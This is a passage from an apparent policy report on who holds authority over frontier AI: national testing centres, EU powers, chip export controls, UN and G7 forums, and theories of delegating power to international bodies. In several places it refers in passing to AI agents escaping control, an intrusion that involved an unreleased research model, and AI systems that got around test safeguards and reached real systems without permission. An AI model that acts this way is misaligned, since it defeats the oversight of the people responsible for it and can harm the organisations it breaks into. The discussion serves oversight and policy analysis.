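| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with companies | UK agencies | None |
| AI Office | Legal powers, clearest once a model is on the EU market | Member states, if they agree | Can restrict or bar sale in the EU |

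The US government recently renamed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Leading developers agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the centre, but no law compels them to. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación, describes a struggling office. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

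CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Other governments face a more immediate loss, because they could read the centre's published reports without asking but cannot demand unpublished ones.

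The UK institute is part of the science ministry and is not a regulator. It has a larger budget and can call on the country's intelligence services, but it also depends on companies' consent, so a company that dislikes its findings can refuse it access to the next model.

The AI Office has the strongest legal basis but the least access to classified information. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's compute threshold, or after the developer knows that it will, so the AI Office can learn of a model before release. Its right to evaluate the model before release is less certain, because most duties begin when the model goes on the EU market. Member states control what classified knowledge the AI Office can use. Their national authorities vet Commission staff for security clearance, and under Article 346 TFEU a member state can withhold information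 if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France, the only EU country with nuclear weapons, could refuse to help design a test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

Europe is also short of evaluators outside government. According to the European Commission, most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. This capacity would evaluate models and developers' safeguards, and developers could use its results to show that they comply with the Act, but it would not certify anyone. Its independence may still be valuable, because the AI Office now receives many outside evaluations from the developers themselves.

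Europeans depend on foreign decisions to use these models as well as to test them. Some developers give their strongest cyber models only to selected organisations, through what the Commission calls "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". While a European power company waits for access, it might have to defend itself against attackers who have a similar model. The Commission promised guidance on fair access by the end of 2026, along with a secure platform where public bodies and critical businesses could try out cyber models. The guidance will not bind developers, but it is supposed to include plans in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access.

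### Chip export controls

The United States controls chip exports, which lets it influence AI development in countries where it has no other legal authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before anyone ships listed technology abroad. The department's rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, so a Taiwanese factory that produces AI chips for a Chinese customer may need a US licence.

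Since 2023 the main test for AI chips has been total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The principal threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The test measures only the hardware and sets no condition on how safely the buyer will train or use a model.

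American policy on chip exports changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Ten EU countries, including Germany and France, were in the most trusted group. The other 17, including Poland and Austria, faced limits on how many advanced chips they could buy, although all 27 share a single market. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it. It had also blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China, but reversed that decision in July. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

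By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If each of Tencent's chips had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of the H200 in a format common in training, and ran at 40% of that peak, together they could pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted its H200 shipments to China.

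Chinese developers can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this loophole. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply them with listed technology. One of the firms was Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties in Congress want to go further in the yearly defence bill. One proposal under discussion would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

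European governments have kept a similar power. Trade policy is an exclusive EU competence, and an EU regulation lists goods with both civilian and military uses, but national authorities grant or refuse individual export licences. They can also add their own controls for reasons of public security. In 2023, after pressure from the US government, the Netherlands did so for some chipmaking machines made by ASML, a Dutch company whose most advanced models have no substitute.

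Chip controls show that national authority over AI can have worldwide effects without a global institution. The countries affected have no vote on the controls and no right of appeal. The controls are also a poor substitute for safety rules, because they slow a targeted country's careful developers as much as its careless ones and do not restrict American laboratories.

### The Dublin meeting

Europe's dependence on the United States and China was among the main topics when EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Three governments had put forward ideas on safety beforehand.

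Finland and Estonia asked in a joint letter for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents. They also wanted Europe to have an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, citing Politico. The two governments also called for investment in European frontier models, which they described as a foundation of Europe's influence over AI.

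Hungary had already made a more specific proposal in an October paper that Politico saw, calling for a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance to spot dangers beforehand. The paper would also require frontier laboratories to have independent evaluators on site, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. None of the three governments was reported as asking the EU to take over national security. Finland and Estonia wanted the EU to develop expertise and a common response, while Hungary's contact points would have remained national.

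The leaders adopted none of these proposals. Their only reported decision on AI was to discuss it again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Their meeting was informal and nobody expected a major decision, as Boursorama (2026) noted. The European Council, where the leaders meet, cannot pass laws, but it can ask the Commission to propose them.

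Much of the discussion was about money. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, put the investment needed for technological independence at €500 billion or more. Infocom (2026) reports that António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, called clear oversight a condition for public trust and named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places where the EU could promote international standards. The leaders said less about what the EU itself should do when an agent escapes.

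On 1 December the EU's digital ministers again discussed how to handle AI internationally. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to speak with one voice in pushing for an international agreement. According to Newsbomb, his French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, acknowledged that some parts of the world see AI safety as their own affair and said she disagreed.

### Can shared information replace a common power to act?

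Hungary's contact points would resemble the EU's existing arrangement for cyber attacks. The NIS2 Directive requires companies in critical sectors to give their national authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. One network of national response teams exchanges technical details and another of crisis officials coordinates the response to large attacks, but neither can give orders to companies.

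Such a network is enough when the countries that receive a warning can protect themselves. If contact points had spread news of the July intrusion as soon as it ended, about three days before Hugging Face disclosed it, organisations across Europe could have checked their accounts and replaced stolen passwords sooner, without the EU needing any power over OpenAI.

But a network can only pass on what at least one member knows, and the alerts of May and June were internal to OpenAI. Requiring developers to report a loss of control promptly, even during internal tests, would fill that gap. Even with that requirement, none of the contact points could have stopped the test.

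National bodies also have reasons to hold information back. Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without their consent, so a warning might reach one ministry but never the engineers who need it. A host government may also hesitate to report trouble at its most valuable company. The network would also rely on the administrations that are late setting up the AI Act's authorities, including Hungary's.

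The near-collapse of Fortis in 2008 shows the risk of relying on cooperation alone. Fortis was a large bank with operations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The three countries' supervisors already exchanged information, and their governments agreed on a joint rescue. But within a week the Dutch state bought the Dutch parts of the bank, because each government answered to its own taxpayers. In 2014 euro area countries gave the European Central Bank direct supervision of their largest banks, though more because of the debt crisis that followed 2008 than because of Fortis.

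Governments that share information can therefore protect likely victims without a common power, and if they trust one another's results, they can do much of the testing without one too. But sharing information cannot replace a power to stop a dangerous activity at its source. The cleared evaluators in Hungary's paper would learn of a danger earlier than a contact point could, but they would need entry to laboratories that are mostly in the United States. American export law can treat showing listed technology to a foreigner as an export, even on American soil. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have added the weights of the most capable closed models to that list, and the US government could still add them if it did not want European inspectors to see them. The EU could respond by restricting sales of a company's models in Europe, but it could not restrict the models the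 company keeps in-house.

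## What authority do international bodies hold over frontier AI today?

No international body has the power to enter AI laboratories outside the EU's reach. Governments have set up several forums on AI since 2023, and groups of them signed two declarations on frontier models in the autumn of 2026, but almost none of this is legally binding. The main exceptions are a Council of Europe treaty, which binds governments rather than developers, and the UN Security Council, which has wide legal powers but can be blocked from using them by any permanent member.

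| Body | Who sits on it | How it decides | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Experts agree reports | Nobody | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Discussion; co-chairs write a summary | Nobody | Nothing |
| UN Security Council | 15 governments | Nine votes and no veto | All UN members, if it chooses | Sanctions or force |
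| Council of Europe AI convention | Governments that ratify it | Mostly recommendations | Those governments, once it is in force | Talks between governments; no fines |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven governments and the EU | Consensus | Nobody; companies volunteer | Bad publicity at most |
| Network of AI safety institutes | National institutes and the EU's AI Office | Agreement among members | Nobody | Nothing |
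| African Union, AI strategy | 55 governments | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote | Nobody | Nothing |
| ASEAN, AI guides | 11 governments | Consensus | Nobody | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Agreement between them | Nobody so far | Nothing |

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 appointed its 40 members to three-year terms. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise the evidence on non-military AI in yearly reports and shorter briefs, but they may not prescribe policies.

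The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He can only encourage them, because the panel has no power to demand documents or test a model. Its members rely on what developers and governments choose to tell them about unreleased models.

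The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Its formal result is a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The summary does not require a vote, so governments that disagree can all attend, but they take on no obligations. The Dialogue matters most to countries with no frontier developer and no G7 seat, since few other forums on AI are open to them.

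The Security Council has far stronger legal powers. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can order measures that bind all 193 UN members. In 2004 it used this power to require every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It could in principle require states to control dangerous AI models in the same way, or to halt a training run. But the United States and China, the main host countries for frontier developers, can each veto such a resolution to protect their own companies. Russia, Britain and France also have a veto.

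The Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. Supporters of giving a global body the power to order a pause could therefore use one that already exists, if the United States and China consented. A new treaty would need the same consent to be of much use, but it could provide inspectors, whom the Council does not have.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in 2025. The EU signed as a bloc and would carry out the convention mainly through its AI Act.

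A government that signs the convention must also ratify it before it is obliged to apply it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States signed under President Biden but would be bound only if a later government ratified.

Governments that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that their own authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They can either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies through "other appropriate measures". They must declare which option they have chosen. Two countries could therefore both comply while one regulated its developers closely and the other relied mostly on existing law.

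The convention requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but leaves that judgment to the party itself. The duty does not cover the training of models.

The treaty's follow-up body is the intergovernmental Conference of the Parties. Governments must report to it within two years of joining and regularly after that. It can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine a government or order a company to do anything. Someone harmed by a government's AI system would do better to go to the European Court of Human Rights, which can already hear complaints against the Council of Europe's members under a different, much older treaty.

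### Voluntary testing and reporting

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD has since set up a questionnaire through which companies can report how they follow the code. Answering is voluntary, and nobody inspects the companies to check their answers. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speech, calls principles without implementation "decoration" and says the value of the process lies in sharing working models of governance. Norway's own example is a scheme in which its data protection authority supervises companies' tests of real systems and publishes the lessons.

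In June 2026, political leaders also met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian. Canada has since used the G7 to promote a "technology stability board", but on 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, would not confirm that the board would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

The network of national AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes run the same tests on the same models, in several languages, and compare methods and results. But the network has no right of access to any model, so each member can contribute only the access it obtains in its own jurisdiction.

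The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 would build on this network. President Macron of France convened about 50 participants, and six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for non-sensitive results.

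They also agreed to improve early warnings of serious incidents, including loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale cross-border damage. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to set up ways to interrupt those models.

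None of this transfers legal authority to international bodies. The declaration leaves safety standards and oversight to "competent national authorities", and a developer that builds a way to interrupt its model still decides when to use it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

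The list of participants was also lopsided. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not among the first signatories, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might choose different ways to oversee models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended. No official EU representative appeared on the list, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a dpa-AFX news report, although the EU is the only authority in Europe that can enforce rules against frontier developers.

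### The African Union and ASEAN

Unlike the EU, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) offer guidance on AI rather than binding rules. The African Union's foreign ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, with a plan that runs to 2030. It encourages members to write national strategies, train people and build data centers, but creates no authority that could question a developer. ASEAN's ministers adopted a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics for companies and governments in February 2024, and expanded it the next year to cover generative AI.

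The African Union and ASEAN can make binding agreements, but slowly. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it entered into force only in 2023, after 15 countries had ratified it. ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, so any one government can hold up a stricter rule. No leading frontier developer is based in either organisation's member states, and neither organisation has a common market regulator like the European Commission that could threaten to keep a model off sale. Their members might still gain from acting together, because a company would care more about losing all eleven ASEAN markets than about losing a single small one.

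### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, at the time of the UN General Assembly. The text, which is less than a page long, begins with the benefits of AI and the risks of frontier models, and refers to AI systems that have recently got around test safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. It then states that AI must remain under human control, that its development and use must follow international law, and that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

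The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
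- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

A company cannot make a test legally mandatory for itself, so the request for mandatory testing would need national laws or a treaty. Testing before deployment would also have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The requested shared incident reports would suit that case better, provided they cover internal tests.

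The proposed institution would help set rules and perhaps help with testing. "Enable verification" could mean that it would send its own inspectors, or only that it would give governments a way to check one another. The text gives it no power to fine a company or stop a training run. When a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, and the governments would decide what to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

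Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb also prefers that model but left the form open so that governments wary of the UN would not reject the idea at once. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown.

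The first signatories came from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* (The Independent Singapore) reports that nine more countries had signed by the end of October. *Estonian PM* (ERR News) puts the total at more than 30.

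At the launch, none of the Security Council's five permanent members had signed, and neither had India, Japan, Italy or Poland. The United States and China still had not signed in late October. The other absences are harder to interpret. France later organised the Paris Call, and Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, so neither seems to oppose international work on AI safety. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit the French, Italian or Polish governments, which still conduct their own foreign policy.

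At a virtual follow-up meeting that Støre and Stubb held on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries begin with a pilot scheme for sharing incident reports securely. His model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The comparison suits AI agents, because the alerts at OpenAI in May and June were near misses. But airlines report to national regulators that can ground them, whereas a company in a voluntary scheme could leave out its most embarrassing cases.

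### The American objections

American officials have objected to international regulation of AI on several grounds, including economic ones. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off, and the United States then refused to sign the summit's statement. The cost of complying cannot explain the refusal, because the statement asked for very little, as Olson complained at the time in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*. Britain also refused, partly because it found the text too vague about global governance.

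Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel five months later, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although it can only write reports.

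Trump has gone further, claiming that the growing calls for regulation result from a conspiracy. He argued against regulation again at the UN on 22 September 2026, the day after the Finnish and Norwegian launch, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

The US government accepts some kinds of international agreement on AI. Nearly three dozen countries have signed a declaration on AI regulatory policy under Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*. Together with Bessent's presence at the Paris meeting and the talks with China, this suggests that the United States will discuss AI in groups it leads or can easily leave, but resists bodies where other countries could outvote it, a position that fits its interests as a host country.

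Supporters of international rules argue mainly that one country's handling of AI affects others. Wong said that effective safeguards need cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Guterres has warned of a race to the bottom on safety. In a March declaration, The Elders (2026), a group of former leaders, rejected the idea that geopolitical rivalry matters more than public safety and called the UN's role indispensable. These arguments make a strong case for sharing warnings and test results, but a weaker one that a UN body would use stronger powers well.

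Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also doubts that a global agreement is the best route. He said that negotiating one would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Slow progress since an earlier appeal supports his point about timing. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) records. A year later, the Finnish and Norwegian call still asked governments only to explore creating an institution. However, enforcing existing law would do little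 for a country whose own law does not apply to the developer.

The EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the American midterm elections weakened Trump, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered an opening but would take time. Congress can pass safety laws if it has the votes, but the president conducts diplomacy, so a friendlier Congress cannot by itself bring the United States into a global body.

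### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have an interest in hearing about each other's AI accidents, whatever they think of global regulation. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Senior officials met again on 20 September 2026, a few days before a summit between Trump and Xi, and promised more talks on AI safety.

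The two governments described the result differently. According to Axios, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, and claimed that both countries had agreed to the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of its own term. The next exchange was due by November.

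A channel for reporting AI incidents suits rivals because neither has to let the other into its laboratories. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American power grid, for example, the channel could keep Washington from mistaking the attack for a military operation. But unless the governments agree on what counts as an incident, each can decide for itself what to report. The channel also doesn't let either side check whether the other is following a safety rule.

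### A hospital in Nairobi

Suppose a Californian developer's AI agents break into a hospital's records in Nairobi. Kenya is as well connected on AI as any African country. Its president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and the country is a founding member of the institute network and a member of the African Union.

Kenya could ask the American testing centre what it knew about the model, but the centre would not have to answer. The UN panel might study the break-in for a later brief, using whatever information the developer volunteered. Months later, Kenya could describe the case at the Global Dialogue in New York. It could also take the case to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any order against the company. Kenya would depend on its own courts and on authorities in Washington, Sacramento and perhaps Brussels for documents, fines or an order to stop.

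None of the seven powers over frontier AI has moved to the global level. Governments have begun to work together on testing without sharing the right to test. International principles influence national laws but do not replace them. Only national authorities and the EU can impose fines, withdrawals or pauses.

Incident warnings are the most likely information to be shared next, since the Finnish and Norwegian call, the Paris Call and the US-China channel all include them. But the three groups have few members in common. The US-China channel would serve the governments of the two main host countries, and Kenya cannot join it. Kenya also has not signed the Paris Call, whose signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic. If the agents that broke into the hospital had set off an alert in California weeks earlier, the Chinese government might have heard of it before the Kenyan government did.

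## Why do states withhold powers from elected bodies above them?

Governments have often given real powers to central banks, courts and international secretariats. The European Parliament is the only assembly elected by voters in several countries to which they have given substantial law-making power. Elsewhere they have accepted direct elections or law-making powers, but not both. Central American voters elect a regional parliament that can do little more than make recommendations. The East African Legislative Assembly passes laws, but national parliaments choose its members, and a bill lapses if any head of state keeps refusing assent.

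Political scientists give four main explanations for why states are reluctant to give these bodies power. Governments cannot tell an elected assembly how to vote, so they lose control over what it decides. Allocating seats by population shifts influence away from states whose power comes from other sources. An elected body can use its mandate to demand more power. And voters may not accept being outvoted by foreigners.

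### Losing control of an agent

In the theory of delegation, a principal gives a task to an agent, who usually knows more about the task and may have different aims. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* applies this theory to international bodies, treating them as bureaucracies that governments can control to varying degrees. Governments control them by choosing their officials, instructing those officials, monitoring their work and limiting their budgets.

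A government loses most of these tools when the agent is an elected assembly. The government does not choose its country's members, and its opponents at home may win more seats than its allies. In the 2024 European election, President Macron's alliance won 13 of France's 81 seats, while the National Rally, his main opponent, won 30. Governments can limit an assembly's powers in the founding treaty, but changing that treaty later usually requires all of them to agree.

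In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish the risk of delegating power from the risk of pooling it. When a government delegates, its agent may pursue its own agenda; when it pools, other governments may outvote it. An elected assembly with binding powers carries both risks, because its members do not answer to any government and a majority of them may come from other countries.

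### Seats and population

Germany has about 83.5 million residents and 96 seats in the European Parliament, or one seat for every 870,000 people. Malta has about 570,000 residents and six seats, or one for every 95,000. A Maltese resident therefore has about nine times as much representation as a German one. The EU's treaties require this imbalance, called degressive proportionality. Larger states get more seats but fewer per resident, and no state may have fewer than six or more than 96.

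If the Parliament's 720 seats were divided strictly by population, each would represent 625,000 people, and Germany would have about 134 seats and Malta one. Germany has in effect given up almost 40 seats to make the Parliament acceptable to smaller countries.

A world assembly would redistribute influence much more drastically. The table compares two ways of dividing seats with each member's current share of votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), an intergovernmental body whose voting weights largely reflect economic size. It uses rounded United Nations population estimates for 2025. The square-root rule, which the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946, is one way to favour smaller countries, because a country with four times the population of another gets only twice as many seats.

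| | Population | Seats by population | Seats by square root of population | IMF votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 million | 4.2% | about 2% | about 16% |
| China | 1,416 million | 17.2% | about 4.5% | about 6% |
| India | 1,464 million | 17.8% | about 4.5% | about 3% |
| EU (27 states) | 450 million | 5.5% | about 11% | about 25% |

The United States can block the IMF's most important decisions alone, because they need 85% of the votes and it holds more than 15%. In an assembly with seats allocated by population, it would have about a quarter of the influence it has in the IMF and no veto. The square-root rule would reduce its influence further, since most countries are much smaller and would gain seats. The EU would do far better under that rule because it would count as 27 countries. A rule that reassured small states such as Malta would therefore give the United States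 another reason to refuse the assembly powers. Like state A in the earlier two-state example, the United States could lose from an arrangement that benefited the group as a whole.

Seat shares are an imperfect measure of national influence, however. *Democratic Politics in the European Parliament* (Hix, Noury and Roland, 2007) showed that members of the Parliament vote with their political group more often than with their compatriots. But this would do little to reassure the United States about a world assembly. Of 1,000 members, about 42 would be American, and they would probably split between two parties. The 172 Chinese members would probably vote together, because the Communist Party would control their selection.

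The distribution of seats also does not explain every government's attitude. India would gain the most, yet for decades its governments have instead sought a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. An ambassador there would follow instructions from New Delhi, while Indian members of a world assembly would include the government's opponents.

### A mandate of its own

An elected body can support its demands for more power by pointing out that people voted for it, which an appointed committee can't do. The European Parliament has been able to make this argument since June 1979, when voters first elected it directly. That December it rejected the European Community's budget for the first time, and in 1984 it approved its own draft treaty for a European Union.

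The European Parliament has also turned limited powers into larger ones. Under the Maastricht Treaty, if talks with the Parliament failed, ministers could still pass their own version of some laws unless an absolute majority of its members voted it down. The Parliament warned that it would try to reject any such text, and in 1994 it rejected one on telephone services. Governments gave up the option in the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. In 2014 the Parliament's main parties got national leaders to nominate the winning party's candidate, Jean-Claude Juncker, as president of the Commission, over the objections of Britain and Hungary.

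A government that fears an assembly will outgrow its original powers therefore has some evidence for that fear. But while the European Parliament could make an existing arrangement awkward for national governments, it could not change the treaties without their agreement. National leaders also passed over all the parties' lead candidates when they next chose a Commission president, in 2019.

### Being outvoted by foreigners

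Majority rule works only if the losing side accepts the result. People in one country usually do, partly because they expect to win some later votes and partly because they see the other voters as members of the same community. Critics of supranational democracy doubt that Germans would accept being outvoted by Italians and Poles in the same way.

Giving small states extra seats may persuade governments to accept an elected assembly, but it may also weaken the assembly's claim to speak for a majority of citizens. When Germany's Constitutional Court reviewed the Lisbon Treaty in 2009, it observed that a vote in a small member state could weigh about 12 times as much as a vote in a large one. This was one of its reasons for finding that the European Parliament does not represent a single European people whose votes all count equally. The Court still allowed Germany to ratify the treaty.

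Governments also worry about being outvoted in bodies that nobody elects. Hooghe and Marks cite the French president Charles de Gaulle, who brought the European Community to a standstill in 1965 because he feared that majority voting would isolate France over farm subsidies. Margaret Thatcher's government, by contrast, agreed to more majority voting in 1986. A study it had commissioned beforehand concluded that Britain had most to fear from majority voting in social and environmental policy, but that vetoes on market reform were the greater danger.

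### Why experts and diplomats meet less resistance

Diplomats on an intergovernmental body follow instructions, which their government can change at short notice. A government without a veto can still trade its support on one matter for help on another. States can keep even more control by meeting in informal groups such as the G7. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) notes that states increasingly use such groups, and that one attraction is that their design lets members delegate very little authority.

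Governments can predict the aims of an expert body with a narrow mandate better than those of an elected assembly, which can change at every election. This helps explain why they have made some expert bodies very independent. The European Central Bank's mandate, for example, can only be changed by a treaty that every member state ratifies. Its main aim is stable prices, so governments knew roughly what the bank would try to do.

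A standard result from models of delegation shows why this matters. Suppose a government wants a decision g and its loss is the square of the distance between g and the actual decision, x. Its average loss is then

E[(x − g)²] = (average of x − g)² + variance of x

In an invented example, the government wants 5, and its loss is the square of the distance between 5 and the number chosen. An expert body always chooses 6, so the loss is 1. An elected assembly chooses 3 after one election and 7 after the next. Its average choice is exactly what the government wants, but the loss is 4 each time. A government that cares only about this loss would prefer the expert body, even though that body never chooses 5.

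If the treaty confined the assembly to choices between 4 and 6, the loss could not exceed 1. Governments can therefore make an elected body more acceptable by narrowing its task. The example also assumes that the government always wants the same thing. When circumstances or public opinion change, an assembly can adapt, while an expert body with a fixed mandate may keep pursuing an outdated aim.

### Delegation and pooling in 72 organisations

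Hooghe and Marks measured two kinds of authority, delegation and pooling, in 72 international organisations as they stood in 2010. For delegation, they checked whether an organisation's secretariat could take the initiative in nine areas, such as drafting the budget or proposing policy. For pooling, they examined six kinds of final decision and asked whether members could be outvoted, whether the result was binding, and whether each state still had to ratify it. They scored both on a scale from 0 to 1.

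The scores for delegation and pooling were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The EU scored highest for delegation, while the IMF and the World Bank scored highest for pooling. The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, was in the top tenth for pooling, but its 300 staff had little independent authority. The Andean Community, a group of South American countries, had a strong secretariat, but its members kept national vetoes.

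Organisations with a broader range of policies delegated more to their secretariats but pooled less authority through majority decisions. An organisation with a single task typically allowed some form of majority decision in three or four of the six areas, whereas one that covered 20 policies typically required unanimity in all but one. Hooghe and Marks's explanation is that governments find a secretariat useful when the agenda is complicated, but a broad mandate makes it harder to predict which decisions will anger their voters.

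Organisations with more members delegated and pooled more authority, probably because vetoes cause more deadlock in a large group. Organisations with one member far more powerful than the rest delegated less. The members' level of democracy made no measurable difference.

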